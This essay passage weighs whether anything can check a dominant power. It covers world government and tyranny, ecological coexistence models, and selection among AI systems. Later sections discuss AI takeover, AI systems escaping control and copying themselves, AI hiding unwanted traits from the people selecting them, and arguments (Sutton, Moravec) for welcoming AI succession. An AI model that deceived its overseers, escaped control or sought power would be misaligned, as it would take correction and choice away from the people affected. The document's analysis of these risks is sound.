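Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He supports this "singleton hypothesis" partly with a historical trend, citing *Nonzero* (1999) by the journalist Robert Wright. Humans have lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now also have regional alliances and international organisations. The next step would be a political order covering the whole world. Assadi describes a similar series in biology, from single cells to simple multicellular organisms, then complex organisms and social groups such as ant colonies.

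The anthropologist Robert Carneiro extrapolated the long decline in the number of independent political units to forecast when only one would remain. The result depends heavily on the period chosen. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of units fell from 100,000 to 200 over 3,000 years. It would have halved about every 335 years, and at that rate only one would remain in a little over 2,500 years. But the United Nations had 51 members when it was founded in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. Anyone who extrapolated from that period would predict more states.

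Assadi's simpler objection is that no single state has ever ruled the whole world and, at least since the beginning of life, no organism has included all other life within itself. Both states and organisms have existed among many competitors, and they can grow larger without ever becoming one. Uniting the whole world may also differ from earlier mergers, because bands and cities often joined for protection against outsiders, and people uniting the whole world would have no outsiders to fear.

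They might have other reasons. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and Bostrom thinks another catastrophe could increase support for a singleton. A movement nobody has heard of yet might also achieve what existing states can't. Assadi points out that someone in the year 600 guessing which state might come to control the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. This is a good reason not to rule out world government, but it doesn't support any particular date for one.

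### The danger of a permanent tyranny

A world government could prevent a future that nobody wanted, but it could also impose one that only its rulers wanted. Caplan (2008) argued in *The totalitarian threat* that a global totalitarian state might be far more stable than earlier ones, because it would face none of the outside pressures that weakened them. He added, in a passage that Assadi quotes, that stagnation might even make its rulers safer, because a ban on all change is easier to follow than a ban on only the changes that threaten the regime.

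Past totalitarian states did not last very long. Caplan noted, in highlights from a draft of the chapter posted on Econlib (2005), that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death and that its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people resume fairly normal lives and moved the country towards a market economy. These examples are only mildly reassuring, because both countries had richer rivals.

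A post on Econlib (2008) gives Caplan's own estimate, which he admitted involved guesswork, of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. This figure isn't comparable with the 25 per cent in the earlier example, because it also accounts for the chance that no world government ever forms. If there were a 20 per cent chance of one forming in that time, his estimate would imply that one in four world governments turns into a lasting tyranny, which is the relevant risk for anyone deciding whether to create one.

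A contributor to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy guessed that, under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far less than 50 per cent, but thought that even a fairly small risk should make people hesitate. Over thousands of years the risk could be much larger.

History offers limited help with these estimates. *Singleton*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong about how someone might study the question, suggests very tentatively that dictatorships are not especially stable, that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent transition, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. If so, how a world government came to power would matter a great deal, because one created by conquest would start at the most dangerous point. But nearly all the evidence comes from countries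 with neighbours. *Singleton* also raises the question of whether the communist governments of eastern Europe would have fallen if their people had had nowhere to flee to. Tokugawa Japan was isolated but not a democracy, and there has never been a large, isolated modern democracy to study.

Other critics doubt that a world government would provide the safety meant to justify the risk. One comment on the post points out that wars between states might become civil wars. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that free and rapid invention is a better defence against black balls than global surveillance, because invention produces antidotes as well as dangers. Better vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could defeat an engineered disease, and a government that slowed research might slow these too. The essay adds that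 a global surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, which would give it reasons to crush dissent and keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. It might also use its power badly, as many governments already do by subsidising pollution when they could tax it.

A commenter complained that the essay exaggerates what Bostrom recommends, since he analyses extreme surveillance without presenting it as the only answer. This seems fair, as Bostrom says his argument doesn't settle whether surveillance or a more unified world order would be desirable overall. But the essay's warning about what a surveillance state would do applies no matter who proposes one. Its argument about antidotes is less convincing, because it works best when people have time to respond, and some weapons may have no antidote. Faster invention also does nothing about selection among digital minds, because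 nobody in that scenario is attacking anyone, and better technology would only make the copying faster.

The sociologist James Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, accepted that government carries risks but replied that anarchy does too. This is the right comparison, although it doesn't establish which risk is greater. Tyranny is a familiar kind of disaster, while a world of joyless or unconscious digital workers is far more speculative but might be just as permanent.

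### A democratic or minimal singleton

Supporters of a singleton can also reply that it needn't resemble the governments people fear. Besides the democratic and internally varied forms already described, Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that the people living under it would hardly notice. It would enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and leave everything else alone. He warns against assuming that a singleton would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their powers.

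This shows that a singleton could be tolerable, but not that the one we got would be. Being minimal also conflicts somewhat with doing the job. To keep joyless minds from taking over, a singleton would have to know about every place where minds could copy themselves. To prevent home-made nuclear bombs, it would have to detect almost anyone who tried to build one. It might have very few laws, but it would need to enforce them more thoroughly than any state has, and a later ruler could use the same powers for something else.

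Democracy would help, though perhaps less than it does in a single country. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that people harmed by a world government couldn't "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere, and that voters would know even less about its policies than about their own countries' policies. A federation could partly answer the first point by letting people move between regions with different laws, but nobody could move away from the rules that applied everywhere, which are the rules a singleton exists to enforce. Hanson has also suggested that a world government might slowly decay for lack of competition, as old companies and legal systems seem to.

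Assadi thinks encouraging multilateral coordination may be more promising than encouraging world government, and there is a good reason to try coordination first. The most powerful agents could still create a singleton later, as long as competition hadn't changed what they want, whereas nobody could leave a permanent tyranny. But once independent colonies had spread far into space, it might be too late for any authority to reach them all. Bostrom adds that in some scenarios surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the dangerous technology, when it would be hardest to persuade people they needed it.

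## The case that evolution prevents lasting dominance

Natural selection has gone on for more than three billion years without anyone maintaining it, whereas elections, treaties and world governments need people to keep them working, and a strong enough ruler can abolish them. Animals that once spread through the world's seas, such as trilobites and ammonites, have died out, and as Assadi observed, no organism has ever absorbed all the others. This may reflect a general pattern in which a successful species becomes numerous, its numbers feed its parasites and use up its food, and mutation keeps producing rivals that can take advantage of its weakness. If the pattern is reliable, evolution is a self-correcting mechanism in the full sense, because it works whether or not the dominant species cooperates.

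### Why common types can lose ground

The most precise version of this idea is negative frequency dependence, in which a type does worse as it becomes more common. The sex ratio is a familiar example. When males are scarce, the average male has more offspring than the average female, so parents who produce sons end up with more grandchildren. Sons then become more common until the advantage disappears, without any animal aiming for an equal balance.

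According to *Negative frequency dependent selection unites ecology and evolution*, two types can last together only if each one's reproductive success, relative to the other's, falls as its share of the population rises. If success rises with share, whichever type gets ahead tends to take over. Wealth and military power often seem to work this way, since a rich state can afford a larger army, which can seize more wealth. This is one reason for caution about applying the biology to politics.

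Ecologists test for stable coexistence by asking what happens to each species when it is rare. If a few members of one species can increase in a place where a competitor has already reached its normal numbers, and the competitor could do the same with the roles swapped, the two can coexist, because each can recover from low numbers however common its rival has become. *Permanence via invasion graphs* traces this test to work on pairs of competitors by several ecologists, including Peter Chesson, who later built much of the modern theory of coexistence on it.

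Species usually need to differ in some way to coexist. *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) describes the ecologist Simon Levin's result that, in a large class of mathematical models, the number of species that coexist stably at equilibrium can't exceed the number of separate factors that limit their growth. These factors include predators as well as resources such as light and nitrogen. If a single resource is the only factor limiting two species in such a model, one of them eventually disappears.

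### How large an advantage the check can absorb

The Lotka–Volterra model, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed separately in the 1920s, shows how strong this protection is. Take two species with carrying capacities of 100 and 80, meaning the numbers that could live in the area if each species had it to itself. Suppose that each animal holds back the other species' growth 0.6 times as much as one of that species' own members would. If *N* stands for numbers, *K* for carrying capacity and *r* for the fastest possible growth rate, the first species grows at the rate

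d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁ [1 − (*N*₁ + 0.6*N*₂)/*K*₁]

and the second follows the same equation with the labels swapped.

When a few members of species 2 arrive among 100 members of species 1, the residents slow their growth as much as 60 members of species 2 would. The area could support 80 members of species 2, so the newcomers increase at 1 − 60/80, or 25 per cent, of their fastest rate. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* derives the general rule that a newcomer's growth rate is the rate it would have alone minus the amount by which the residents reduce it. Species 1 can also invade species 2, because 0.6 × 80 is 48, well below species 1's capacity of 100. The two populations stop changing when *N*₁ + 0.6*N*₂ = 100 and *N*₂ + 0.6*N*₁ = 80, which gives 81.25 of species 1 and 31.25 of species 2.

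The outcome changes as species 1 gains a larger advantage:

| Capacity of species 1 | Growth of species 2 when rare, as a share of its fastest rate | Final number of species 1 | Final number of species 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 81.25 | 31.25 |
| 120 | 10% | 112.5 | 12.5 |
| 130 | 2.5% | 128.1 | 3.1 |
| 140 | −5% | 140 | 0 |

Species 2 can no longer invade once 0.6 × *K*₁ exceeds 80, meaning *K*₁ is above about 133. With these coefficients, two species can coexist only if neither's carrying capacity is more than about 1.67 times the other's. If they competed more closely, with coefficients of 0.9, the limit would be about 1.11, and species 2 would die out even in the original example.

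Chesson's *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000) makes the same point in general terms. Stabilising mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits its competitors, which protects species when they are rare. Large enough differences in average fitness can overcome that protection.

In the third row of the table, species 2 passes the test and would last forever in the model, yet species 1 outnumbers it by about 41 to 1. A bad winter could kill the last three animals. Coexistence in the ecologist's sense means only that a species persists, even if it has almost no influence over anything.

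Species in real communities can recover less easily than in the model. Some have an Allee threshold, a population size below which they decline towards extinction, for instance because animals can't find mates. Clark and colleagues also distinguish between communities that recover from any disturbance and those that recover only from small ones. They add that in communities with many species, even if each one can increase when rare, they won't necessarily all coexist.

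### Starfish, rainforest trees and fossils

Field experiments show that such checks exist in nature. In 1963 the ecologist Robert Paine began removing a predatory starfish, *Pisaster ochraceus*, from a stretch of rocky shore in Washington State. The stretch was about eight metres long and two metres high, and he left a neighbouring one alone for comparison. The starfish ate mussels, and without it the mussels spread over the rock and crowded out other animals and seaweeds. Paine reported in 1966 that the stretch without starfish had gone from 15 species to eight.

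This is good evidence that a predator can stop a strong competitor from taking over. It is also evidence that the arrangement was fragile, because it depended on one species that a man could remove with a crowbar.

In rainforests, many specialised enemies may keep any one tree species from dominating. In the early 1970s Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell independently proposed that insects and diseases which attack one kind of tree build up around its adults and kill the seeds and seedlings nearby. A common tree would then have trouble replacing itself, leaving room for rarer ones. In an experiment in Belize published in 2014, Robert Bagchi and colleagues treated seeds and young seedlings with fungicide, and the diversity of the seedlings fell, as the hypothesis predicts. Insecticide changed which species grew but did not reduce their diversity, so fungi seem to have maintained the diversity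 there.

Soil organisms can have similar effects. *Plant-soil feedbacks promote coexistence and resilience in multi-species communities* models two plants that change the soil they grow in. They coexist when each makes the soil worse for itself than for its competitor. Microbiologists call a related process among bacteria "kill the winner". A virus that attacks one strain spreads fastest when that strain is abundant, so a strain that grows quickly enough to dominate also becomes the best target.

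Fossils provide evidence over much longer periods. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen compared how long the members of many fossil groups had survived. He found that within a group, the chance of extinction was roughly constant however long a family or genus had already existed. If 10 per cent of the genera in a group died out every million years, a genus that had lasted 20 million years would face the same 10 per cent risk in the next million as a new one. Van Valen explained this with the Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that a species has to keep adapting just to maintain its chances of survival, because its competitors, predators and parasites are adapting too.

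Later researchers found exceptions, including fossil sea animals whose younger genera died out faster than older ones. But even if Van Valen's law holds only roughly, it counts against the idea that long success can make a species safe. Supporters of the biological case can add that human institutions are far younger than any of these genera, and that there is little evidence for confident predictions that those institutions will last.

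### Diversity without protection for any species

This evidence is not enough to infer a good future. Invasive Plants Western USA, a website on plant invasions, quotes Chesson's distinction between two meanings of maintaining diversity. In the first, a fixed set of species continues to coexist. In the second, the number of species stays high over long periods while particular species die out and new ones arrive. Paine's starfish maintained diversity in the first sense for a while on one shore. Van Valen's fossils are evidence only of the second, since nothing had protected any of the species or groups whose extinctions he counted.

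Constant replacement could satisfy an observer who cared only about variety, but not anyone who cares about particular people, animals or ways of life. If a disease killed most people and another species eventually flourished in their place, human dominance would be over, but few would say this had corrected humanity's mistakes.

The processes are also slow and indiscriminate. A mammal species typically lasts about a million years, long enough for a dominant one to do enormous harm before it goes extinct. And harming other species doesn't make extinction more likely unless the harm also hurts the species causing it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the example of lions, which often kill cubs fathered by rivals so that the mothers will mate again sooner. By one estimate, this causes a quarter of cub deaths. A gene for kindness to all cubs would disappear,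 because lions that carried it would leave fewer descendants.

Evolution can make an early advantage permanent. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes the Cambrian explosion, more than 500 million years ago, when large animals appeared in great variety. Many left no descendants, while the survivors founded the major groups that exist now. Species have appeared and gone extinct since then, but the basic range of animals depended a lot on which early animals happened to survive.

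### How humans escaped the checks

Humans are the obvious test of whether evolution limits dominance, and the evidence so far counts against the idea. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that humans contain about 0.06 gigatonnes of carbon, livestock 0.1 and wild mammals 0.007. By this measure, humans make up about 36 per cent of the mass of all mammals, livestock 60 per cent and wild mammals 4 per cent.

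This happened quickly. According to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together. Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while the wild total has more than halved. The Weizmann Institute, where several of the researchers work, puts the present wild total at about 60 million tonnes, which would make it about 5 per cent of the weight of all mammals.

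Wild animals are hard to count, and estimates depend on the method. Luca Santini and colleagues proposed working from local population densities, which gave 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, answered that about 85 per cent of this came from ten species and that the resulting populations were unreasonably large. Comparisons with the time before humans spread are even less certain. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that wild mammals have declined about sixfold since then, but warned that the early figures are very hard to establish. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* criticises people who repeat those figures for largely ignoring the warning. These uncertainties do not put the present imbalance in doubt, because even doubling the Weizmann figure for wild mammals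 would raise their share only to about 10 per cent.

Biomass is an imperfect measure of dominance. Bar-On and colleagues note that termites weigh about as much in total as people, and that arthropods as a whole weigh many times more. Yet neither group has much control over what humans do. Livestock also outweigh people, and cattle are very successful by the usual evolutionary measure, but people decide when cattle breed, what they eat and when they die. A species can be extremely common and have no power, so a process that limits how common species become may not affect which species has power over the others.

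Humans got around the usual checks mostly by changing their behaviour faster than other species could evolve. People who exhausted one kind of prey could hunt another or take up farming. They killed large predators and later learned to treat infections. Disease still spread more easily in crowded populations, and in the 14th century the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people. But the population eventually recovered, and no other species had taken humans' place in the meantime.

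Defenders of the evolutionary case can say that it is too early to judge, because *Homo sapiens* is only about 300,000 years old and could still ruin the conditions it depends on. This is true, but it makes the theory less useful, because people living now can't rely much on a correction that might be a million years away or might consist of humanity destroying itself.

### Restraint among separate colonies

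Evolution might limit a dominant species by making it restrain itself. An article in The Conversation on predators that avoid overhunting explains how this could happen without foresight. A predator that eats as much as it can may thrive locally until its prey runs out and its colony collapses. Colonies that eat more moderately last longer, so they have more time to send out migrants, who found new colonies with the same habits. Computer models by the article's author and colleagues showed that restraint could evolve this way, which many biologists had doubted.

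This only works if there are many colonies that rise and fall separately. The article suggests that something similar could once have happened to human societies, when a people who exhausted their land collapsed and more careful people moved in. In a connected world, a careless society harms people elsewhere and may not suffer itself. A single global civilisation that ruined its environment would have no careful neighbours to replace it.

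The article's example of an unrestrained predator is the lionfish, an Indo-Pacific species that spread rapidly in and around the Gulf of Mexico. Ecologists feared that few other reef fish would survive it. Instead, lionfish numbers on Gulf reefs fairly soon began to fall while native competitors remained, apparently because the lionfish had undermined their own dominance by overexploiting their prey.

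Native animals fared worse on Guam. Brown tree snakes reached the island around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and by the late 1980s they had eliminated most of its native forest birds. Snake numbers later fell as prey grew scarce, but by then the Guam flycatcher, which lived nowhere else, was extinct. The invader declined in both places, but its decline could help only the native species that had survived until then.

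Humans are more like the snakes than the lionfish in that they can switch to other food when a prey species disappears. They also have no places left to colonise where native species are doing better without them.

### Natural selection among AI systems

A challenger that could displace humans would probably have to adapt faster than they do. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems could be such a challenger. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. None of these conditions requires genes or living things. Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three because they will differ in their goals and abilities, developers will base new ones on old ones, and customers will adopt some more than others.

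The traits that spread needn't be good for people. In one of Hendrycks's examples, companies forbid their AI systems to break the law, but a less responsible company tells its system only to avoid getting caught. That system has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. Systems may also spread because they merely look useful, or because their owners find them too inconvenient to switch off. Hendrycks calls such behaviour "selfish" without implying a conscious motive, just as a liver fluke needs none to hijack an ant. Even if some developers built altruistic systems, he expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

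Selection acts once per generation, and AI generations could be very short. A person takes about 20 years to become a capable adult, while a program can copy or alter itself in moments. Hendrycks adds that microprocessors run at least a million times faster than neurons. A machine that could think a million times faster than a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to consider each second of a conversation.

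His history of web browsers shows both the appeal and the weakness of evolution as a check on dominance. Microsoft used its monopoly to favour Internet Explorer, requiring it for some websites and preventing users from removing it. Users left anyway as better browsers appeared, and Microsoft issued the last version in 2022. But the same competition made Google's Chrome so dominant that Microsoft now builds its own browser on the same underlying technology.

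If Hendrycks is right about AI, the same could happen to humanity. Evolution would have brought down the most dominant species on Earth, as the biological case predicts, and replaced it with a stronger one. Hendrycks quotes scientists who seem untroubled by this prospect, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is content to be a small part of a universe moving towards greater complexity. Hendrycks replies that they confuse evolution with progress. Arms races waste resources and cause suffering without leaving a species better off than its ancestors, and selfish individuals can exploit a population of altruists until the altruists are gone. AI systems could get trapped in such conflicts as easily as animals do. He wants people to counteract this selection by designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

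In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich think he infers too much from Lewontin's conditions. Dog breeding satisfies all three, yet it has produced many meek, obedient dogs, because breeders killed aggressive ones or stopped them from reproducing. The conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Selfishness tends to spread when selection is blind, meaning no intelligent agent is choosing. People choose which AI systems to develop and release, so Boudry and Friederich think domestication is the better comparison.

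They accept that competition might push developers towards results none of them wants, but point out that it hasn't always made dangerous technologies more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy, although critics had expected commercial pressure to make it more dangerous. Consumers wanted safety, regulators required it and accidents were expensive. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

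A dog breeder can see when a dog bites, and an airline passenger is both the customer and the likely victim of a crash. The buyer of a ruthless AI system, by contrast, might profit from it while it harmed other people, and might never find out what it had done. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to understand than an aircraft and has much wider uses, but answer that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, though breeders sometimes got it wrong, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous.

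Deception is a harder problem for the comparison, because a system that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This answers Hendrycks's evolutionary explanation better than it answers the worry itself, because a system could, as they acknowledge, acquire bad aims in training without generations of selection. They also stress that domesticated systems aren't necessarily safe, since an army could breed obedient ones to kill people. They agree with Hendrycks that systems that escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computing power would be a grave danger.

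On balance, their objection succeeds against the claim that selection will make AI selfish by default, but not against the claim that selection would do so if people lost control over which systems got copied.

Humans might survive losing that competition if they and the machines needed different things. Scientific American's article points out that bacteria persisted after larger organisms evolved, and some came to live inside them. Machines don't need oxygen or food, and might prefer the outer planets. In the Lotka–Volterra model, this would mean low competition coefficients. If the coefficients were 0.1, species 2 could persist against a rival with nearly ten times its carrying capacity. But machines that stayed on Earth would want land and energy, which people also use, so the coefficients could be much higher. Even if the coefficients were low, humans would survive as bacteria do, without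 much influence over what the machines decided.

Boudry and Friederich end with a speculation that weakens the case for relying on evolution to limit power. They argue that blind selection has mattered less as human intelligence has grown, because people now control the breeding of their livestock and increasingly design their own technologies and institutions. A superintelligent AI would have even less reason to leave its development to chance. A dominant party with that much control could decide which of its potential rivals reproduced, and so prevent new challengers from emerging. Cattle vary and inherit their traits like any other animal, but they won't evolve to escape human control while farmers choose which of them breed.

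## The case that the dominant party's values matter more than checks on it

How well a cow lives depends mostly on what its farmer wants. Someone who expects a dominant party to gain as much control over everyone else as farmers have over cattle may conclude that that party's values matter far more than anyone's power to restrain it. On this view, a check transfers control of part of the future from the dominant party to others, so it does good only if they would use that part better.

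Suppose a ruler would produce value *R* with all the world's resources, and other people would produce value *O* with them. A check that moves a share *s* of the resources from the ruler to the others changes the value of the future by *s* × (*O* − *R*), which is a loss whenever the ruler has better aims. Britain in the 19th century is a possible example. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, notes that many countries stopped trading and owning slaves because of British pressure. A coalition able to resist the British navy would have checked the world's strongest sea power, and it could have prolonged the slave trade. But Britain's colonial subjects had good reasons to want such a check, so the example shows only that checks can do harm.

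### Who would replace humanity

Even if humans went extinct, the long-run future could still depend on the values of whoever replaced them. In his essay on lock-in for Forethought, MacAskill estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would develop high intelligence and rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. It would have hundreds of millions of years to do so before Earth became uninhabitable. If no such species appeared, or if all life on Earth died, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

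If both chances were 50 per cent, the region would have a 25 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5) of staying empty after human extinction. If the replacements would be as good as humans, preventing extinction would then have about 75 per cent less long-run value than it first seems to. MacAskill gives the same figure as an example. If the replacements would be a third better than humans, preventing extinction would have no long-run value, and if they would be better still, it would do harm. This calculation leaves out the deaths of the people alive at the time, which would be terrible whoever came afterwards.

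These percentages are guesses. As far as anyone knows, evolution on Earth has produced a technological species only once in more than three billion years, and nobody has found any aliens. But unless the chances of a replacement are close to zero, anyone who wants to save humanity for the sake of the distant future needs a view on how humans compare with their possible replacements.

MacAskill makes a similar point about AI. A system that took power from humans would probably build a civilisation of its own, so people who call this a long-run disaster must think its civilisation would be worse than ours. He suspects most readers do. But he sees no strong reason to be confident about that comparison while refusing to judge whether the future would go better under American or Chinese hegemony.

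### Welcoming artificial successors

If values matter and species doesn't, humans might have no reason to object to losing their position to machines with good values. The roboticist Hans Moravec took roughly this view. In a passage quoted on the website organism.earth, he predicted a "postbiological" world in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" had usurped it, and he distinguished this future from oblivion. Moravec's *Robot* (1999) described intelligent machines as children of our minds that would learn our skills and "share our goals and values". According to the headline of a 1995 *Wired* interview, recorded in Elon University's database of predictions, he expected robots to become as smart as people by 2040 and then displace them as the dominant form of life, but he wasn't worried because he thought the robots would love us.

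His optimism would be reasonable if the machines kept human values, but Hendrycks's argument about selection among AI systems gives some reason to doubt that they would.

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, relies less on shared values. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession to AI, or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton encourages people to feel positive about this succession, while Assadi, who also starts from the lack of a common authority, fears a future that nobody chose.

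One reason he gave was that understanding intelligence would be a great success for science. Another was that he regards the change from living things that reproduce to things that designers make as one of the four great stages of the universe. He also thinks people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring and take pride in them. Finally, he asked how much control one species on one planet should have over the future, and said that humanity's record so far was not very good.

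Patel agreed with the four steps but not with the comfort Sutton drew from them. He pointed out that the Nazis were human and that nobody would gladly hand power to future Nazis because of kinship. He preferred to treat AI systems as parents treat children, by giving them good values without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents can still teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

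Patel seems to have the stronger argument. Sutton's four steps are about who will hold power and imply nothing about whether the new holders will use it well. Sutton also said that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with succession being inevitable, since people who didn't want successors would get them anyway.

Sutton doesn't support narrow control of AI in the meantime. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he favours "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit. At another event, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. If such systems can suffer, this is a serious objection to controlling them, whether or not they would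 make good rulers.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that these ideas might spread because the risks of AI are painful to think about, and people can relieve the discomfort by coming to see the replacement of humanity as desirable, heroic or inevitable. This is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, though a comforting belief can still be true.

### AI that obeys one person

Other writers expect humans to stay in charge but disagree about how many will. Seth Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any person. Herd thinks the first very powerful systems will probably follow instructions, so one person or a small group may end up controlling them. He wrote the essay during a debate with another forum user, cousin_it, who expects such a future to be terrible.

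Herd accepts that powerful people have often behaved appallingly, but blames much of this on the insecurity of their power. Most monarchs who lost power risked death or torture for themselves and their families. Monarchs also needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers had reasons to lie. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that he crippled production in later years. A ruler with a loyal and honest ASI would have no rivals to fear and no need to exploit anyone, and could ask for the truth at any time. Herd concludes that "secure power probably purifies". He gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance of good or very good outcomes if one person gains lasting control of ASI, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance of very bad ones.

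Herd thinks giving such AI to everyone would be more dangerous. Some owners would use it to invent weapons or build stronger AI, and others would need a defence against every new kind of attack. As with Bostrom's home-made bomb, preventing misuse might take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold supreme power anyway. Herd still regards a single ruler as only the least bad option. He thinks a small cooperative group would be safer, and that it would be better not to build such AI until people understand it much more fully.

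His opponent's main historical example is Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and also ruled the Congo. Belgians did well under him while the Congolese suffered horribly, which suggests that the difference in power mattered more than the ruler's character. Herd answers that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with ASI would not need to take anything from anyone. cousin_it replies that people a ruler doesn't need may fare no better, as Native Americans found when the United States wanted their land and not their labour. A ruler might also refuse an AI adviser that questioned his decisions.

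A commenter on Herd's essay objected that wanting a profit doesn't excuse cruelty, since most people have chances to gain by hurting someone weaker and decent people don't take them. Herd responded that a ruler needn't be especially decent, only somewhat more kind than sadistic, because one person can enjoy only so many galaxies alone and would give up almost nothing by being generous.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a ruler might want every galaxy, since he could collect them for their own sake or want ever more shrines to himself. They also estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn, although they could give far more without living any worse. Billionaires are an imperfect test of Herd's theory because they still compete with one another, but he admits that there is no perfect test, since nobody has ever held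 completely secure power. His main case study of earlier abuses, Russian serfdom, is weak support, since he says he learned everything he knows about it by asking AI models. The argument gives some reason to expect less deliberate cruelty from a secure ruler, but far too little to justify 90 per cent confidence.

Tom Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, asks whether a human ruler would be better than an AI one. Like Boudry and Friederich, he thinks developers can select for better behaviour than blind evolution did, partly because they can monitor AI systems closely. But if an AI system seized power, that would show that at least part of its training had failed. Even so, its developers might have given it fairly good aims while failing to make it obedient. A person who seized power might be vengeful or sadistic, which Davidson thinks less likely in an AI.

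*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, which its author calls a rough research note, leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, but it gives a strong reason for doubt. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, which reward productivity and success but do little to encourage kindness. Such a system might fill the future with efficient projects that have no value to anyone. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average.

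### Whether rulers would come to agree

The identity of the ruler would matter much less if everyone who thought hard enough about morality reached the same correct view. A surprising number of people who read drafts of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay believed that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. On this view, the dictator would work out what was valuable, come to want it and produce it.

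For this to happen, the dictator would have to be right about what is good and motivated to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would be, even with superintelligent advice. People with very different moral views now agree that health and wealth are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. With much better technology, someone who valued only pleasure might want to create beings in undifferentiated bliss, while someone who wanted people to get what they prefer might find such lives nearly worthless. Their views could diverge like two people walking in different directions from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after 100 miles.

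Their argument doesn't depend on whether morality is objective. If moral claims can be true regardless of what anyone thinks, the truth may be so strange that some people choose not to learn it and others learn it but don't care. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see why people with different starting points would reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted to maximise pleasure might disagree about which experiences were best, and so about what to do with most of the universe.

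Good advice might not solve this, because people choose their own advisers. Politicians today pick advisers who broadly share their views and ask them how to put those views into practice. Herd expects most people to end up caring about others' freedom and welfare while keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. Long reflection could lead to this, but a ruler who began with strict religious beliefs might ask only for help carrying them out, and would face no public pressure to defend them.

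### Buying a better future

Good values might prevail without general agreement if the people who held them could bargain with everyone else. In *Moral Trade*, Ord compares this to two children swapping packed lunches because each prefers the other's. People with different moral views can likewise make trades that each side thinks make the world better. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering.

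The gains could be much larger in the distant future. Suppose most people would be satisfied with a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, while a minority wanted as many happy lives as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could also pay the majority to treat them well, if treating them well was cheap.

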